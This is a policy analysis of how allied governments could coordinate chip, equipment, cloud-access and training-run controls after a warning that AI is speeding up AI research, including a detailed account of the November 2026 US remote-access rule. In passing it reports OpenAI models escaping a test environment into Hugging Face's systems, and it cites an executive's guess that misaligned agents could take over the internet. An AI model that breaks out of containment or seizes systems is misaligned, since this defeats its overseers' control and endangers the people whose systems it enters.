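# Coordinating allied export controls and compute measures after a warning of AI acceleration

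## The warning, the chip supply chain and the states that would have to act

Export controls on AI hardware forbid firms to send advanced chips, or the machines that make them, abroad without a government licence. The United States began using them on a large scale in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of chips used to train AI models and the equipment to make them. No country makes an advanced chip alone, so the United States has spent much of the time since trying to get its allies to match its rules, with uneven success.

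The same governments would face a harder version of that job if one of them concluded that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and asked the others to act. They would have to agree on which exports to stop. They might also want to restrict the very large training runs that produce the most capable models, and cloud access, which lets customers use chips over a network without ever possessing them. All of these measures target compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Governments can do little to stop the spread of algorithms, which travel as text, but compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and only a few firms in a few countries can make those chips.

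### What would count as a warning

An AI acceleration warning is one government's statement to others that AI systems are now speeding up AI research enough to call for a policy response. A statement that AI is powerful or dangerous would not count, because the government has to claim that AI itself is causing the faster progress, which is the hard part to show.

OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist released in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), illustrate the difficulty. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and log-perplexity is the average negative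 logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, and fits two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by roughly 2 percent a year before the break and 14 percent a year after it. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that also appears on the chart.

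That change is striking, but it does not show what caused it. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and gained the benefits of two years of ordinary human research at once. An anonymous comment carries little authority, but the argument rests on public facts and fits the data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumes with GPT-5.3. Almost any recovery would look steep after such a flat period.

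The measurement has problems too. OpenAI concedes that the sample of unseen text is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, and takes the record as further reason to believe that progress is accelerating. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve with the article, so outsiders can now compare two companies. A government could fairly cite METR's finding when it asks AI companies for more data, but the finding would be weak as the sole ground for asking an ally to give up billions in exports.

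Britain has come close to issuing a warning of this kind. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior members of Parliament, and read from a letter by the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by a committee member, quotes the letter as saying that companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The institute called the extent of the effect "highly uncertain", including whether AI could come to build better AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling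 every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had dropped below five months. These figures show faster progress but, like the loss curve, don't show what caused it.

The British statement meets most of the definition of a warning given above. It comes from a government, addresses other governments, makes a claim about AI speeding up AI and calls for a response. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails (human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for public benefit) and a plan to negotiate them through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes in 2027. It proposes no export controls or limits on compute. The G20 also includes China and Russia, which makes it an unlikely place to agree controls that have so far targeted those two countries. By late September, heads of state had also issued a joint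 statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to it for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

The British statement therefore does not show whether, or how quickly, allies can align controls after a warning. That evidence has to come from precedent, especially the 2022 controls on Russia, the chip-equipment talks between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the 2026 disputes over US rules that extend to allies.

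### What an export control does

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a listed item, technology or service abroad without a licence. To get a licence, which covers particular sales, the exporter tells a government agency what it wants to sell, to whom and for what use, and the agency approves or refuses.

How the agency judges applications matters as much as what is on the list. An agency that reviews applications case by case lets many sales through, while one that applies a presumption of denial will refuse unless the exporter can persuade it otherwise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the rules of the main chip-producing allies in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. It describes the US licence requirement for advanced chips bound for China as a ban in practice, because applications generally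 meet a presumption of denial. Japan reportedly chose not to apply one to its 2023 equipment controls. Two allies can therefore publish identical lists and have quite different controls, and outsiders may not be able to tell. An earlier CSIS study, *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, notes that the Dutch government might never publish a change from one kind of review to the other.

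Export controls can depend on the item, its use or its buyer. The US rules of October 2022 included the first two kinds. A list-based control covered 11 types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips, and no Chinese-owned plant could expect a licence for any of them. An end-use control covered a much longer set of machines that can make both old and new chips, and sellers needed a licence for these only if the buyer's plant made advanced chips. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processor chips, therefore lost access to both sorts of machine for its plants making 14-nanometre chips, but could still buy the general-purpose ones for its plants making older 28-nanometre chips. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chip technology; smaller is newer.) An end-user control applies to a named organisation, as with the US Entity List, a register of firms and institutions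 that need a licence to receive US goods.

These controls cover goods that leave the country that makes the rule. The foreign direct product rule also extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Under the version Washington issued in December 2024, a South Korean company that builds a chipmaking machine in South Korea needs a US licence to sell it to a plant in China if the machine contains any chip made with US equipment. CSIS concludes that this equipment is so widely used that effectively every chip on earth qualifies, so the company would need the licence. South Korea may be exempted if it adopts an equivalent control. A foreign company that ignored the rule would risk US penalties and the loss of American parts and software, which few firms in this industry can do without.

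No ally has a real equivalent of the American rule. Japan lacked one in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal, and it defeated much of the purpose of the licensing requirement.

### Who makes what

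An advanced AI chip begins as a design, usually by an American company that owns no factory. A contract manufacturer, most often in Taiwan, then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print each pattern with light, and other tools deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. The processor is packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Thousands of these packages go into a data centre, and a cloud company may rent them out to customers anywhere. The consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip can cross borders 70 times or more.

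| Stage | Where the leading suppliers are | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | United States | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands; Japan for older types | ASML; Nikon, Canon |
| Mirrors, lenses and lasers for lithography | Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf |
| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron; ASM International |
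| Wafers, light-sensitive coatings, pure chemicals | Japan | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |
| Fabrication of AI chips | Taiwan; South Korea at smaller scale | TSMC; Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron |
| Cloud services | United States | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle |
| Data-centre sites | United States and China; also Japan, Malaysia, the Gulf states and several European countries | Cloud companies and local operators |

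Lithography is the most concentrated stage. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which makers of the most advanced chips need. Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the world market for scanners, including older types, in 2019, according to figures in CSIS's study of the three-country deal.

Market share is only a rough guide to a government's leverage, however. The better measure is how long a cut-off customer would need to find or build a substitute, which depends on what the other suppliers do. A firm with a third of the market for something that takes ten years to learn to make gives its government far more leverage than a firm with 90 percent of a market that rivals could enter in six months.

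### Backfilling, and who can block a measure

Backfilling means sales by one country's firms that replace what another country has stopped selling. It can start at once where a rival product already exists, but US planners in 2022 had to worry about a slower kind, in which rivals would first have to develop the product. American firms were the only or the dominant suppliers of several types of chipmaking tool. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of those lines because entering them would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable market share. A unilateral US ban would have made entry more attractive. A Dutch or Japanese entrant could have had the large Chinese market to itself, used the revenue to fund its research, and then competed with American firms everywhere else. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American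 tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Those numbers are untested judgements from early 2023. China has since had almost four years to work on its own tools, so the first number is probably too long by now. The gap between the two matters most for an alliance, and US officials took the same view. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that the job was to make sure China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

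A government can therefore spoil a joint measure by staying out of it if its firms already sell the item it covers, or could start selling it before the measure has achieved its purpose. Few governments are in this position, and which ones are depends on the measure.

The Netherlands can block exports of EUV machines alone. The Dutch government stopped licensing their export to China in 2019, well before the wider controls. Japan could also block exports of machines for immersion lithography, an older method that can still produce fairly advanced chips. Germany's role is less obvious because German firms make parts that are very hard to copy, rather than complete scanners. China's leading lithography company, SMEE, has relied on foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. If Germany did not take part, China could still obtain components despite a ban on finished machines. The United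 States has the most leverage over deposition, etching and inspection tools, but Japan and the Netherlands could eventually make an American ban ineffective.

The United States has stronger formal authority over the chips themselves. American companies design most of them, and the foreign direct product rule covers those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. But Washington still needs Taiwanese officials and TSMC to find out who is behind an order, and Taiwan said publicly in 2022 that it would support enforcement. South Korea matters because it makes high-bandwidth memory. The December 2024 US rules restricted this memory even when it ships from South Korea, so Seoul can either write its own control or live under an American one.

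Any country that hosts data centres can provide a way round a restriction on cloud access, and far more countries host data centres than make lithography machines. But no single host can block such a restriction the way the Netherlands can block one on EUV machines, because none offers anything unique.

Any of these governments could issue the warning, and Britain has nearly done so, but a limit on large training runs would depend mainly on the United States. Most of the companies that train the most advanced models are American, as are the largest cloud providers, so a limit that the United States declined to join would miss most of the runs that had prompted the warning.

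## Deciding what joint measures are for and which act soonest

A government that accepts a warning of AI acceleration may want its allies to help with either denial or restraint. Denial means keeping chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud services and models away from a rival, which in the current proposals is China. Restraint means slowing AI development inside the coalition, or at least watching it closely enough to slow it later. Britain's guardrails of November 2026 lean towards restraint, while nearly all the controls that allies have written since 2019 serve denial.

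Measures that deny China computing power and measures that restrain AI developers barely overlap in their effects, and they need different partners. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped all sales of chipmaking equipment to China, no laboratory in California would finish its next model later, and if the United States capped training runs at home, China would keep every chip it has. Denial depends on the chip-producing allies, none of which is home to a leading developer of AI models. Restraint depends on the governments with authority over the leading developers, which means the United States first and then China. A lasting agreement on restraint therefore probably needs China to sign it, even though China is the target of denial.

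### A coalition that shares chips and withholds them

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for denial in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. If current trends hold for another year or two, he expects AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which a state could put to work on weapons, intelligence or science. He compares a country three years behind at that point to a medieval army facing Second World War Marines.

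From that premise he argues that democracies should form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking equipment freely within it and work together to deny both to adversaries. The coalition would start with like-minded states and admit others as they met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He calls two bills before Congress a good first step: MATCH, on chipmaking equipment, and OVERWATCH, on chip sales. The plan includes some restraint, since he wants members to coordinate safety testing and governments to be able to block dangerous models. But in June he did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly. The technology site The Decoder called the result Cold War logic in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

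A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had put the American lead over Chinese models at several months or more. Anthropic thought tighter controls could extend that lead to between 12 and 24 months. It cited an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and noted that Chinese laboratories themselves blame export controls for their shortage of compute. Anthropic also argued that a longer lead would help safety, because when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

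The figures are good evidence that China is short of chips. They are weaker evidence that the shortage improves safety, because a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so nobody has used it that way. Export controls give American companies room to slow down but do not require them to. China could also shield its best laboratory from the shortage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* forecasts that Beijing will pool chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can nearly match American ones in training. If acceleration depends on the few most capable developers, that laboratory's cluster matters more than China's total chip supply.

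Such a coalition would also need steady leadership, which Washington has not provided. In May 2025 President Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule, which broadly restricted access to American chips. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies need a consistent American position to follow, especially the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose industries plan around it. The Dutch government could reasonably object to ASML giving up Chinese customers while Nvidia regains some.

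### Risks that cross the coalition's borders

Jordan Ryan answered Amodei on 13 June for the Toda Peace Institute in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan accepts Amodei's account of the danger and welcomes his call for binding regulation, but thinks the international half of the plan does not fit the danger. A pathogen designed with an AI model, or an AI system that escaped control, would harm people in states inside and outside the coalition. Ryan argues that a closed group of friendly states has trouble achieving the verification and legitimacy needed to manage such risks. Verification requires access to the places where the risks arise, and legitimacy requires that the governments expected to obey the rules helped to write them.

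Ryan models his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which included rivals as well as allies. He wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI "before the next major leap in capability", with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

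This argument is hard to answer when the goal is restraint, because a chip ban doesn't let the allies see what is running in a Chinese data centre, and an accident there could hurt them anyway. It is a much weaker objection to denial, because a customs service can stop a shipment without China's consent, even if Beijing thinks the rule is unfair. The nuclear precedent also supports Amodei more than Ryan allows. From 1975 the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, met as the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on sensitive sales, alongside the treaty and its inspectors.

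The greater difficulty is how long negotiation takes. Ryan cites the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members worked for a decade on a verification protocol before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should begin designing verification early, which is sensible before a warning. But a government that expected trouble within months could not wait for the General Assembly to act.

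### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with 1,224 signatures, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They add that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

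Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. The letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused some of the company's training after the breach and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

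Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. A count quoted by Mowshowitz, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at only 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that senior people in the industry take acceleration seriously, but it is little help in choosing a measure because it doesn't mention chips or export controls.

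Signatories' comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show that they also disagree about what the tools should be. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather have the companies design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. Dean Ball of OpenAI would start with only the United States and China and let other countries follow. That would largely leave out the Netherlands and Japan, whose cooperation is essential to denying technology through export controls. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did not write the letter and finds it too soft, doubts that better security or oversight could contain machines that had seriously begun to improve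 themselves.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later by the AI Futures Project, argues that Washington could order a slowdown at once with almost no preparation, for instance by making companies spend most of their compute on serving customers, though some versions might need an act of Congress. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slowing down at home would therefore slow China somewhat as well. An agreement with China could gain years, possibly decades, but would take longer to arrange. If nobody had prepared a way to verify it, each side might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

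### Pursuing both aims at once

By September Amodei also wanted restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies, with their governments' support, coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that these governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he described the last step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

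Beijing objected to this combination. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits to needing China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Less than two weeks later, though, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the terms. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American controls on chips and equipment were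 in force throughout, so such controls evidently do not rule out talks. They may still rule out limits on development, and the September agreement contains none.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, would reverse Amodei's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would turn to slowing China down only if it seemed set on racing regardless. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a coalition with a long enough lead could give itself that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any plausible lead.

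Allies that could not settle this argument could still agree to find out where the chips are. Enforcement agencies need this information to catch smugglers. Inspectors would also need it to verify a slowdown, because an agreement fails if a country can train models in undeclared data centres.

### How long each measure takes to have an effect

Even a measure that allies adopt immediately may have no effect for years. A chipmaking machine has to go into a factory, the factory has to make chips, a data centre has to install them, and a developer has to train a model on them. A control on one stage works only after the goods already past that stage have gone through the remaining ones. The delays below are rough estimates counted from when a measure takes effect, so they exclude the time governments need to agree on it.

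| Measure | Main aim | Delay before it affects AI systems | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chipmaking equipment | Denial | Several years | Factories keep the machines they have; the loss shows up first in later chips, then in models trained on them |
| Ban on advanced chips | Denial | About 6 to 12 months for running models; one to two years for new ones | The buyer keeps its existing chips and loses only additions, which it would have needed time to install and use |
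| End to cloud access | Denial | Days or weeks | The chips are already running, but the provider has to identify the customer |
| Limits on training and AI research at home | Restraint | Days or weeks | The companies are within the government's reach, but auditors need access to check compliance |
| End to model access | Either | Hours | The provider runs the model itself and can refuse the next request |

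Equipment controls work slowly. The effect of the 2019 ban on selling EUV machines to China became apparent in SMIC's output only around 2023. Buyers can lengthen the delay by stockpiling before a control takes effect. Chinese firms imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, two-thirds of it from Japan and the Netherlands, according to Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*. Allies could get results somewhat faster by withdrawing maintenance and spare parts for machines already in China, which Anthropic also favours. How much faster would depend on how many parts Chinese factories have in stock.

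Chip controls also don't affect the chips a buyer already has. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told investors in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips for several more rounds of training. Smuggling and uneven enforcement among allies, both listed as problems in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, weaken the controls further. But new chips would matter sooner than usual in an acceleration, because once AI systems do research, a laboratory can use a new chip to run more of them as soon as it is installed, without waiting to train another model. A ban on new chips also has a larger effect when the world's stock of chips is growing faster.

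Cloud controls restrict the use of chips that a chip ban has missed. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was possible because US law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Closing their cloud accounts would immediately take away that capacity, but would not affect chips inside China.

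Model access is the quickest to cut off, as Anthropic showed in mid-2026 when it suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Cutting it off would also hamper distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. But Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks its customers. A provider also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

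Measures that take effect quickly can still have little effect. Amodei's November proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The numbers depend on one speculative forecast of AI progress, but this explanation is plausible without it. On these figures, the 60-day rule would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

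### If the warning gives only months

Amodei suggested in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one executive's guess, but a government warning could involve a similar timescale. Over that period, a new ban on chipmaking equipment would not change the outcome. A new ban on chips might reduce the number of AI systems a rival could run towards the end of the period, but would have almost no effect on which models it had.

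Allies know these two controls best. Officials have template rules, lists of items and experienced licensing staff for both. They have much less to work from on cloud access, and hardly anything on training runs or access to AI models. Allies in a hurry would be tempted to extend their existing lists because they could do so quickly, but the resulting control would take effect after the danger had arrived.

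Slow measures are still worth having in case the warning is wrong about the date. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the value of controls depends largely on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or a decade or more. A chip ban has time to work within two or three years, while an equipment ban has time to work over a decade, but by then China also has time to build its own industry. Gradient Flow expects China to get around the controls entirely within five years, while Anthropic sees little sign that it will catch up. The best time to impose an equipment control is therefore several years before a warning, and allies with gaps in theirs have good reason to close them before a warning comes.

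The companies could move faster than any government. In a September 2026 letter, state legislators asked them to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, open to independent checks, arguing that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such an agreement would not cover cloud customers or developers outside it. With only months to act, the government that issued the warning would need cooperation first from the US government, then from the countries that host American companies' data centres. Talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments about equipment could start at the same time, but no action in the first months would depend on them.

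## Restricting cloud access and large training runs across borders

Until 19 November 2026, US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia, even though those companies could not legally buy them.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export law deals with things that move, such as machines, technical drawings and software. A company that rents a chip over a network receives none of these. It sends data and instructions to the chip, which does the computation and returns the results.

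The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US Commerce Department's export controls. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took much the same view of software on American servers, which it did not consider exported if foreign users could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

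For AI, this reasoning leaves out the most valuable part of the transaction. The customer's results can include the weights of a new model, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system.

The law also treated buying chips very differently from renting them. Since November 2023, anyone sending advanced chips to a company headquartered in China has needed a licence, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, as the law firms Crowell & Moring (2026) and Greenberg Traurig (2026) explain. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy a rack of chips without a licence, but it could rent the same rack from a local operator.

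Firms built large businesses on this difference. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). In *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, Michael Parekh (2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that sites in Malaysia had become a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on chips unlawfully, but an operator that only rented them out could fairly say that BIS had told the industry for years that this was allowed.

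### Three years of attempts to close the gap

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resold their services, to verify who each foreign customer was and who owned it, much as banks do. The idea came from a 2021 presidential order about hackers who rented American servers. Providers and resellers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted particular customers or countries.

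The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own servers. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order on which its AI provisions were based.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). A cloud provider whose customer exported such a model without a licence could be liable for aiding the violation. The provider was therefore supposed to ask what the customer planned to do with the model and apply for a licence if necessary (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). Companies had 120 days to prepare, and BIS abandoned the rule just before that period ended.

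The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to the data-centre company Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would explicitly give Commerce power over remote access, a power it lacks under the 2009 opinion.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began to use licence conditions for the same purpose. When it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, it required buyers to screen their customers for unauthorised remote users. Applicants also had to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. This was a form of customer identification, but it applied only to companies that needed one of these licences.

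### The rule of November 2026

The rule now in force is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS put it on public display on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it binds companies before the agency has heard public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The first part is an end-use control on advanced chips. A company needs a licence to export them, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS will review applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

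The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026), so a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that Amazon could import without one. The rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026), and their governments will probably ask for it.

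According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted at one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

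A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of peak speed, a common rate in practice, it would perform about 10^25 operations a year and need more than ten years to reach 10^26. But a tenant just below the threshold could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open models of late 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.8 million chip-hours on a close relative of the H100.

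Small experiments are harder to stop than large training runs. A large run needs its chips close together and tightly connected, but a laboratory can spread hundreds of separate experiments over several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. If AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, many of those experiments matter. The rule is therefore better suited to stopping a rival's next big model than to slowing its research. BIS also needs to clarify whether an operator with a dozen small Chinese tenants should count them together, because its summary refers to supplying "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another.

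The rule requires a licence for moving or reassigning the chips and makes the customer's identity a reason for requiring one. This is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how some accounts describe the rule, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services but not entirely abandoned it. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported, so the rule probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents it there. The House bill would give Commerce a firmer basis for closing that gap.

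BIS issued the rule but did not write it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the work was done "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported before the autumn that a draft could reach industry as soon as September. Chinese customers and their cloud providers therefore had weeks of warning, although the rule formally gave them three days.

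### A Chinese tenant in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur wants to rent 2,000 H100s for a year, and a Malaysian operator with no American parent offers to install them in Johor. The chips have a combined TPP of about 32 million, well above the threshold.

The operator orders servers from a manufacturer, which must apply to BIS for a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and the operator is not American. It would need one even if the only customers were Malaysian banks. The manufacturer must also ask the operator who will use the chips, and the operator must ask the subsidiary who owns it, up to the ultimate parent. Because that parent is Chinese, the second licence requirement, for supplying a Chinese company, also applies. The subsidiary does not apply for anything, and the American rule does not require the manufacturer or the operator to get permission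 from the Malaysian government.

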